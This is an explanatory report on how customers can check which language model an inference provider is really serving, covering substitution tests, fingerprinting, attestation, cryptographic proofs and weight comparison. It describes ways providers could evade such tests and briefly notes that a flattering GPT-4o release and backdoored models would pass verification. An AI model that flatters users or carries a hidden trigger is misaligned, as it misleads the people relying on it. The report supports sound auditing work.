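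Before counting such answers, the software finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores sum closest to zero. This adjustment removes most of the effect of honest serving choices, which tend to shift all the answers together. Rerouting affects individual answers, which still stand out afterwards. The test then compares the number of answers scoring above 3 with a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated honest batches under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, found the count that only 5% of batches exceeded under each, and used the highest of these counts.

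Mei and colleagues collected about 144,000 real answers for $30. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on the 26 endpoints they classed as honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Outsiders could not confirm which endpoints were honest, so the team relied on documentation and a short probe. To create the dishonest cases, they mixed in real answers from other models.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same Qwen model. When it answered 10% of ordinary user requests, the test caught it in 41% of audits with 100 requests, 69% with 200 and 93% with 400. Limiting answers to 30 tokens gave the test less evidence, and these rates fell to 19%, 33% and 62%. With 200 of these short answers, the test raised an alarm only if at least eight stood out. About 20 came from the substitute, so in the roughly two-thirds of audits that raised no alarm, most of the substitute's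 answers passed for genuine. With 200 requests, the test caught substitutes from other model families at least 99% of the time.

The test failed in one case, when the older Qwen release came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers. The detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic rerouted.

The researchers also adapted the two earlier tests to allow the same wide range of legitimate configurations. With 200 short answers and 10% rerouting, both adapted tests had zero power. Much of the original tests' sensitivity seems to depend on treating only one configuration as honest. Too narrow a range, however, causes false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the range, their test flagged the Qwen developer's official endpoint in 27% of audits.

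### Naming the model behind an endpoint

If an endpoint fails a test, LLMmap, a tool published in 2025, can help the customer identify which model is running there instead. It asks questions chosen to get different answers from different models, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the closest match in a database of known models. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with eight questions. If the model is missing from the database, the tool can at best name a similar one.

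*Real Money, Fake Models* used LLMmap for the most detailed audit of unofficial resellers so far. These services often sell in countries where the model developers do not, and they don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 187 academic papers whose results relied on 17 of these services. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down before the researchers wrote up their results.

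The team tested eight models at each of three resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The model sold as GPT-4o-mini at one reseller resembled the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Two resellers seemed to serve DeepSeek's reasoning model with its reasoning switched off.

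The headline failure rate of 46% counts all 11 mismatches, but in four of them the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A cheating reseller has little reason to make such a swap. Some of these may be LLMmap's mistakes, although it made few in a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps, while the character comparison wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

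A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good performance. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% at each, compared with 84% at Google's own endpoint. The researchers could not establish why.

Miao, Huang and colleagues describe a simpler fingerprint in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). They ask a model to pick an option from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour some options, and these preferences differ between models. The team asks five such questions 1,000 times each at a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own, and records how often the model picks each option. To audit a reseller, they then ask it each question 50 times.

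For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. It pools them to estimate how often each option should appear if both endpoints had the same answer probabilities, then adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the options. The result gives a *p-value*, the probability that two identical endpoints would differ by at least this much.

Some questions distinguish a given pair of models well and others not at all, so the method combines the questions' p-values in a way that lets one revealing question be enough to detect a difference. It converts each p-value *p* into tan[π(½ − *p*)] and averages the results. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.001 becomes about 318. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average is about 64, which converts back to an overall p-value of 0.005.

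Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, including close relatives such as two Claude models. Their test clearly separated honest endpoints from substituted ones. For the four models they studied in detail, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. In simulations that mixed stored answers, the method could also identify the substitute and estimate its share of the traffic. With an even split and 50 answers per question, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points.

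The test's main weakness is that it can raise an alarm when only the model's configuration has changed. The team kept the right model in place but changed its instructions or settings in 26 ways. After small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its audits, but the other three models often set off alarms. DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the time when it was told to reply in lower case or in a structured data format. A customer who gets an alarm should therefore ask the reseller about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

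### Endpoints that return actions instead of text

When an agent calls a tool, some services return only the instruction for the tool and discard the accompanying text, which leaves little for text-based tests to analyse. Wang and colleagues instead use the model's choice of tool as the fingerprint. Their test gives a model neutral requests, such as scheduling a meeting, in 20 situations that each offer several interchangeable tools, such as three calendar programs. It repeats each situation 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools. It then compares how often the endpoint and a trusted copy picked each tool, using random splits to judge the difference, as in the character comparison.

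The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model compared with itself. When the researchers added three different hidden system messages to five models without changing their weights, the tool test raised one false alarm in 15 trials, compared with three for LLMmap, eight for the rank test and ten for the character comparison. Even a system message containing a single space set off the character comparison for three of the five models.

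Hidden prompts are common enough to matter. Anyone can test for them at almost no cost by checking whether the provider reports more tokens in a request than they sent. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases because the provider had added instructions.

They then compared nine open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter with local copies. Seven endpoints passed the tool test, two passed the rank test and one passed the character comparison. Outsiders don't know which results were right, but the extra failures on the text-based tests are consistent with the evidence of hidden prompts at five of the nine endpoints. In a check of closed models, nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own endpoints.

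Whether a test should react to hidden prompts depends on what the customer wants to know. A company investigating fraud wants a test that ignores them, but a company that has validated a model for customer service would want the test to flag them, because an instruction added by the provider could change what the model tells people.

The tool test is poor at detecting partial substitution. The endpoint passed when GPT-4o-mini answered half of the requests for GPT-4o. With a newer pair of OpenAI models, it passed even when the smaller one answered 60%. Wang and colleagues argue that a dishonest provider can save only so much money if it has to use the real model for this many requests, but it could still save quite a lot.

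### Watching one endpoint over time

A customer without a trusted copy can use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference. Gao and colleagues note that their test works unchanged if *P* stands for last month's answers and *Q* for today's. This is the only one of these comparisons a customer can make for a closed model on its developer's own service. It does not depend on supplier-issued labels such as OpenAI's fingerprint codes, which varied too much to be useful.

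Some newer methods save tokens by choosing sensitive prompts. One of them, B3IT, uses "border inputs", where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the system changes which one is more likely. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that these prompts have to be found separately for each model. Their method, IRIS, looks for substitution instead. It uses the same probe for every model, works out from the data how many requests it needs, and estimates what share of the traffic another model is answering.

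A company can prepare for such comparisons by collecting a few hundred answers on the day it approves a model, with the model's settings fixed and recorded. If a later test raises an alarm, the company should repeat it with fresh answers. If the two tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will give a false alarm once in 400 times on average.

The comparison shows that something changed, but not what changed. When monitoring flagged the host Parasail in December 2025, for example, the cause turned out to be new hardware. The comparison also can't detect a substitution that was already in place when the customer collected the first answers.

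### How much of the sceptics' case still stands

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the methods available in early 2025 and concluded that no software-only check works reliably against a provider determined to cheat.

Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it claim to be something else. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they scored around 50% on quantized copies, the same as guessing. Standard exams did little better, as Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Requiring identical answers with the randomness turned off did not work either, because over 100 prompts the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy.

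Cai and colleagues got better results from *log-probabilities*, numbers that some endpoints return to show how likely a token was, according to the probabilities the model assigned. These respond to small changes in the weights, but they also vary with the chips and software. The tester needs the weights for comparison, and the provider has to supply the log-probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that the team surveyed supplied none, and most of the rest gave them only for the few most likely tokens.

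The newer tests answer part of this criticism. The table gives their cost and their record against partial rerouting.

| Test | Trusted reference | Requests per audit | Provider's charges | Partial rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character comparison | Text from any trusted copy | 200–250 | Under $1 | No detection at 10% when allowing for legitimate variation |
| Rank test | Weights, run locally | 100 | Not reported | No detection at 10% when allowing for legitimate variation |
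| Count of surprising answers | Weights, run locally | 200 | $0.007–0.155 | Detects 10% in most settings |
| Pick-an-option questions | A trusted endpoint | 250 | $0.003–0.048, after $0.06–0.96 for the reference | Estimates the share, in simulation only |
| Choice of tools | A trusted endpoint or the weights | 1,000 | Under $1 | Can miss 50–60% |

Cai and colleagues found that the character comparison did no better than chance when a provider rerouted only 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy of the right model. The test by Mei and colleagues usually detects rerouting of 10% of requests, but they rerouted requests to other models and counted some quantized copies as legitimate. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding on quantization. A customer who cares about precision should ask for it in the contract, because a text-based test is unlikely to reveal an 8-bit copy.

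A provider could still evade these tests by sending any prompt that looks like a test to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The five pick-an-option questions are especially easy to recognise because they are fixed and each audit repeats them 50 times. Wang and colleagues tried to fool their own test by fine-tuning a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools. The small model passed in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones, so testers can defend themselves by keeping some questions private and replacing them often. The rank test and the count of surprising answers are harder to recognise because they use ordinary prompts and need only one answer to each. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works. A company could make its audits even harder to spot by drawing the prompts from its own traffic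 and sending them from its usual account.

The rank test and the count of surprising answers need the weights, so they cannot check closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. The other methods can compare a reseller with the developer's official endpoint, provided the official service has not changed since the tester collected the reference. Testers have no more authoritative reference for checking the official endpoint itself. A customer could compare it with the same model on a cloud platform, but if the two differed, the test could not show which one was right.

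## Proving from inside the server which model ran

A provider that cooperates can give its customers better evidence of which model ran than any outside test can. It can run the model on a processor that signs a statement of what it loaded (attestation), attach a mathematical proof to each answer, or record traces of the calculation for someone else to check by recomputing them. Attestation is fast but relies on hardware protections that researchers broke in 2025. Proofs avoid that reliance but take dozens of times longer to produce than the answer itself. Recomputation takes little compute, but the checker needs the model's weights.

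### How remote attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system never receives. It can also produce an *attestation*, a hardware-backed, signed statement of which software and data it loaded. An AI server needs two such areas, because the main program runs on an ordinary processor, usually from Intel or AMD, and most of the arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have this feature.

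Suppose the online shoe shop wants to check its inference provider before sending it a shopper's message. In a design like the one Cai and colleagues built, the check works as follows.

1. As the server starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and a small start-up program. It combines the hashes into one value, the *measurement*, which changes if any component changes. The start-up program then checks everything on the disk.
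2. The inference program hashes the file of weights and compares the result with the expected hash. It also creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the public key into a report and signs it with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The GPU signs a report of its own. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an Nvidia Hopper GPU creates a signing key each time it boots and certifies it with an identity key built into the chip.
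4. The shop's software checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the value the provider has published. It also looks for a random number that it has just sent, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
5. Only then does the shop send the message, encrypted so that only the program holding the private key can read it.

### What the provider has to publish

To let outsiders connect a measurement to a program, the provider has to publish the source code of the inference software and enough instructions for them to build it and get the same measurement. Otherwise the report proves only that the server runs some unknown program, which might send every second request to a cheaper model. The provider should also record the published measurements in a public log, so that it cannot show different values to different customers.

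The provider can keep the weights secret because the customer checks only their hash. The published code shows that the program hashes the weights, and the attestation confirms that this code is running, so the customer can trust the reported hash. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the correct hash from the public file. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes.

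Attestation would let customers of closed models check which model they are using, which they cannot do now. Ristea and Mavroudis compare the attestation report to the hash of a file, since any change to the attested configuration produces a different report. A bank could record the hash when it tests a model and later reject answers that come with a different one. An auditor who examined a model before release could publish its hash, and buyers could check that they were getting the same weights. They could not learn anything else about the model from the hash, such as its size or how its developer trained it.

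This works only if the measured software includes the whole serving configuration. If the provider loads the system prompt from an unmeasured file, it can change the prompt without changing the report. But if the provider measures everything, routine maintenance changes the report too. OpenAI's steadiest snapshot returned 37 different configuration codes in two months. A provider that changed its servers that often would have to publish and explain each new measurement. Reporting the hash of the weights separately would at least let customers see that only the surrounding software had changed.

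### Who offers it, and how much it slows a model down

The largest deployments so far serve consumers. In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements are in the log, so the user doesn't have to compare them. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google chips. Both companies built these systems mainly to protect users' privacy, but the same reports can show what software is running.

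Businesses have fewer options. Small firms such as Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems sell access to open-weight models on attested Nvidia hardware. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of four major vendors and found that none offered attested inference through its API. Anthropic has studied the technique with the security firm Pattern Labs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes it as something the company is researching and building, and lists protecting the company's own model weights as the first reason to adopt it.

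Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100, a Hopper GPU, with and without this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) made the same comparison on newer B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they changed only the protection setting between runs.

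| Test | Conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B on one H100 | One request at a time | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B on one H100 | 64 requests at once | 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, on four B200s | Tuned | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight B200s | Tuned | About 3% |
| One B200 | Serving software as shipped | 35–39% |
| One B200 | The same workload with patched software | Under 1% |

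The large slowdowns come from communication between chips. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, producing a token took 181 such instructions, and protection made the step 2.4 times slower. Bundling the instructions so that the GPU could replay them as one reduced the slowdown to 4%. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed.

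Cai and colleagues see hardware attestation as the strongest answer to model substitution, because even a provider that recognises tests cannot get a genuine processor to sign a false measurement. They say the main barrier is adoption, because customers cannot use attestation unless the server's owner has set it up. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and that the usual design requires particular GPUs. The GPU requirement matters for a developer like Anthropic, which also serves Claude on chips made by Amazon and Google.

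### The attacks of late 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the processors that attestation depends on. All three used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board that cost about $50. The board behaves normally and passes the checks while the server starts. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects the processor's reads and writes to other memory locations. This let the team read and change protected data on Intel's older SGX system. On AMD's SEV-SNP, it let them defeat attestation, so a tampered machine appeared genuine.

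WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic and did not alter it. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By watching for repeats with equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers recovered the secret key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations.

These two attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the older standard. TEE.fail extended them to DDR5, affecting the newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems that AI servers use. It showed that someone with a stolen Intel key could sign reports for software that was not running in a protected area. It also showed that this undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, because an AI workload could pass attestation while running unprotected.

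An attacker needs physical access to the server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system as well. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre can reduce the risk.

That reply is reasonable for a company that worries about hackers or other cloud tenants, but much less so for a customer who suspects the provider. A provider that owns its servers has both kinds of access. Attestation offers more protection when the inference provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, because cheating would require the cloud company's help. Apple tries to reduce the risk of tampering by photographing its servers' components in detail and fitting tamper switches before the servers leave the factory. Ansari assesses 20 ways to govern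 running models, including attestation, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a hybrid design in which an ordinary GPU does most of the work for part of the model, and a protected program on the main processor checks the results before using them. An organisation using this design doesn't have to trust the GPU, but it still has to trust the main processor.

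### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights turned a given prompt into a given answer. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value computed from the weights that ties the provider to those weights. It then generates a proof for each answer, which the customer checks against the commitment with ordinary software. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the weights.

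Checking a proof can take far less work than running the model because of a technique called *sumcheck*. Running a model mostly consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and each result is a long sum. Suppose the provider claims that a sum has the value *H*, where the terms are the values of a formula *g* for every combination of *n* zeros and ones:

*H* = Σ *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The provider sends a formula *s*(*X*), which it says is the sum over all the other variables when *x*₁ is set to *X*. The customer checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *H*, picks a random number *r*, and asks the provider to show in the same way that *s*(*r*) is correct. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. At the end the customer needs a single value of *g*, which the provider must justify from its commitment.

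A provider that lies about *H* must eventually send a false formula. Two different formulas of degree *d* (the highest power of *X*) agree at no more than *d* points. If the customer picks *r* at random from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, the chance that a false formula matches the true one at *r* is negligible. In practice, software derives the random numbers from a hash of the earlier messages, so the two sides do not have to exchange them.

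*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used this technique to prove every layer of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, on a single GPU. Proving took 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens and just under seven minutes for one of 16,384, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At public prices the shorter proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Per parameter and per token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a leading system from 2024.

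Other systems show how quickly the field is moving, and how uneven it is:

| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large (2019) | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a GPU | Not reported |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 53–77 tokens a second on one H100 | Not reported |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | About 44 tokens a second on one GPU | No |
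| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | Yes |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the figures for Attestable, a start-up, as early results that the company published itself. FlashProve is Anthropic's system. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which partly explains the speed.

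The speeds are not directly comparable, because the proofs cover different things. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the point where the reply ends. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it still accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

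Sable's proofs leak enough information that about 19,000 of them would let someone reconstruct the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models. The proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check. Solberg therefore expects auditors to use them, rather than customers who want a proof with every answer. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 MB.

Both systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. Rounding in ordinary inference varies with the chip and its workload, but a proof needs exact arithmetic, so the developers replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matches the original's most likely token at 86% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. A provider that offers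 such proofs has to serve customers the whole-number version, because otherwise the proof would cover a model they did not use.

Song considers this mismatch a more basic flaw than the cost, and proposes checking random parts of the provider's normal calculation, allowing for rounding. If half of the calculation is wrong, each random check has an even chance of missing the problem, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this low because a dishonest provider could privately generate proofs until one passes.

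However, the default setting guarantees nothing if less than half of the calculation is wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has so far proved complete answers only from small models, taking 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion parameters. Song has also not finished showing that the newest version keeps the weights secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method that keeps much less secret. The provider commits to all its intermediate results, then reveals those along one path through the model, together with the weights involved. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM takes 388 seconds.

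### Recomputing part of the work

Anyone who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. Checking is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. The checker also needs to test only a sample of answers.

Checking which model ran is difficult because machines running the same model can produce different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. A useful check has to ignore differences caused by rounding and still detect a real change.

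*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The provider packs them into 258 bytes and sends them with the answer. The checker then runs its own copy of the model on the same text and compares the two sets of values.

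Computers store such numbers as a string of digits and a power of two, called the exponent. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Across several GPU types and software versions, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in any of these tests. It was much worse at telling 8-bit from 16-bit calculation, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning or very small prompt changes to be hard to detect.

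TOPLOC also has a loophole. A provider can write the answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and submit the numbers from that run. They will match perfectly, because the check shows only that the advertised model processed the text.

DiFR closes this loophole by checking the choice of tokens. If the customer sets the seed that starts the model's random choices, the checker can reproduce them. For each candidate token *i*, common serving software calculates

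*z*(*i*) = *l*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*)

where *l*(*i*) is the model's own score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *g*(*i*) is a random number fixed by the seed. The token with the highest *z* wins. The DiFR score is the gap between the checker's winner and the token that the provider returned. If "boots" scores 14.2 on the checker's machine and the provider returned "shoes", which scores 14.1, the gap of 0.1 could easily be rounding. A gap of 5 could not. Honest providers return exactly the expected token more than 98% of the time, and the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

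Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after about 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also report that the method detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank test mostly failed to do. A second version, which compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does, detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens.

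Tolerating noise makes the method less sensitive. When the team accepted several types of hardware as legitimate, the method could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on one Qwen model. One popular software package differed from the reference about as much as compressed memory did. The checker has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable, because this can't be determined from the measurements alone.

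Customers can already use DiFR on open-weight models without help from the provider. At a temperature of zero, the model makes no random choices, so the customer and provider don't need to share a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model for those requests and a different one for the rest. To check normal traffic, the customer needs to set the seed and know exactly how the provider's software uses it.

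### Choosing between them

| | Attestation | Cryptographic proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the customer must trust | The chipmaker, and everyone with physical access to the server | The mathematics and the proof software | Whoever recomputes, which can be the customer |
| Cost | 1–3% of speed when tuned | Roughly 40–90 times the cost of reading the text | One fast run of the model for each answer checked |
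| What the provider must do | Run special hardware and publish its software | Generate proofs, usually for a whole-number version of the model | Share seeds or internal values; nothing for tests at temperature zero |
| Closed models | Yes, by hash | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Only if the developer gives the checker the weights |

All three checks identify which model ran but don't test whether it behaves well. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 would have passed all three under its own hash. So would a model with a *backdoor*, behaviour trained to appear only when a particular trigger is present, because the backdoor is part of the weights being verified. The checks do let an organisation confirm that the model running is the same one that produced a given set of behavioural test results.

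A company that uses an open-weight model through a host can start with recomputation, which needs only a copy of the weights and a few hours on a rented GPU. If it also wants to keep its data private from the host, it can pay for an attested server. A company that uses a closed model has to wait for its supplier to offer a way to check. Attestation would be the easiest to ask for, because it barely slows the model down and the developer would only have to disclose a hash of the weights and the software that serves them.

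## Tracing which model another was made from

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. The announcement did not name a base model. Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn had sent the editor's traffic through a small program that displayed each outgoing request. One request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged it had been a mistake to leave this out.

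Customers learned about the base model only because of an oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in the previous version, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well. Intercepting a neutral name would not have revealed the base model. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's staff found a second clue when they tested Composer 2's *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens, and it matched Kimi's exactly.

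Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued to train Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. In *Model Drop*, handyai (2026) reported that Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same copy of Kimi K2.5, with Cursor doing 85% of the computing. These figures measure Cursor's share of the computing, not how much of Kimi remains in the finished model.

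Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use, but the largest products must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) puts the threshold at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor had around 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), so it had probably passed the revenue threshold. Moonshot's staff at first publicly questioned whether Cursor was complying, but on 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated it and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreement is private, but a model's owner can agree different terms with a partner, so the display rule may never have applied to Cursor.

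Cursor also keeps Composer 2's weights private, so its customers could not check themselves which model it was made from. When both models' weights are available, anyone can compare them, which gives much stronger evidence than a name in a log.

### What two sets of weights reveal

An investigator can compare two models' architectures, tokenizers and weights. The architecture is the easiest to check, because a short configuration file lists the number of layers, their width and similar details. But a matching architecture is weak evidence that one model was made from the other. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build models from the same standard parts, so two models can match without sharing any training.

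Tokenizers can be misleading in the same way. StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, although neither model descends from the other. A developer can also give a derived model a new vocabulary, so a different tokenizer does not rule out common ancestry.

The weights are much harder to match by accident. Investigators can write each model's weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate their *cosine similarity*:

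cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of the list as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Identical lists score 1. In unrelated lists of random numbers centred on zero, the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. For *n* entries, their sum typically grows in proportion to √*n* and the denominator in proportion to *n*, which gives a score near 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. With 100 million entries, the standard deviation is 0.0001, so a score of 0.001 would be ten standard deviations from zero.

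Suppose fine-tuning adds changes that are unrelated to the original weights and one-tenth as large overall. The copy's similarity to the original is then 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 0.995, almost 10,000 standard deviations above chance. If the changes were three times as large as the original weights, the similarity would be 0.32, still more than 3,000 standard deviations above chance.

Unlike independent random numbers, some groups of weights follow similar patterns in every model, so unrelated models can score further from zero than the formula predicts. Researchers therefore also measure the similarity of models they know to be unrelated and use those scores as the baseline.

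### Finding a disguised copy

Someone who wants to pass off a copied model as new can rearrange its weights without changing its answers, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If they swap two neurons and make the matching swap wherever other layers use those neurons' outputs, the model calculates exactly what it did before. But a simple comparison of the two models' weights now pairs the wrong ones, and after enough swaps their cosine similarity falls to about zero.

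Rescaling works because models repeatedly pass their internal numbers through *normalisation* layers, which adjust them to a standard size. If the developer doubles the numbers before such a layer, the layer cancels the change. Flipping signs also works if the developer makes a matching correction later in the model.

Rotation is subtler. In each layer, the model turns every token into two lists of numbers, a query *q* and a key *k*. The product of one token's query and another's key helps determine how strongly the second token influences the first. If the developer rotates both lists by the same matrix *U*, the product stays the same, (*Uq*)·(*Uk*) = *q*·*k*, but the weights that produce the queries and keys may look completely different.

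In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out which of these changes don't affect the output of a common type of language model, and designed a test that undoes or ignores them.

1. The software takes the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain and looks up their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model.
2. It compares every position in one model's embeddings with every position in the other's. A standard matching algorithm then finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. This recovers the original order, and the signs of the matched similarities show which positions someone has flipped.
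3. The software applies the same reordering and flips to the weights that produce queries and keys in each layer.
4. It compares the realigned weights using *centred kernel alignment*, then averages the results over all layers.

The last step compares the relationships between the rows of each table of weights instead of individual entries. If *X* is such a table, *XX*ᵀ lists the dot product of every pair of its rows. Applying a rotation *U* to the table gives (*XU*)(*XU*)ᵀ = *XUU*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, so rotation has no effect. Dividing by the overall size removes the effect of rescaling.

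Zeng and colleagues tried the test on 60 pairs of related models and 90 unrelated pairs. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, while most fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 99% against the original. They ran other tests on the same pairs, with the alarm threshold set to allow 1% false matches:

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs detected |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | Realigned query and key weights | 100% |
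| HuRef | Combinations of weights that reordering does not change | 86.7% |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | How widely the attention weights vary in each layer | 75% |
| PCS | The weights themselves, by cosine similarity | 43.3% |
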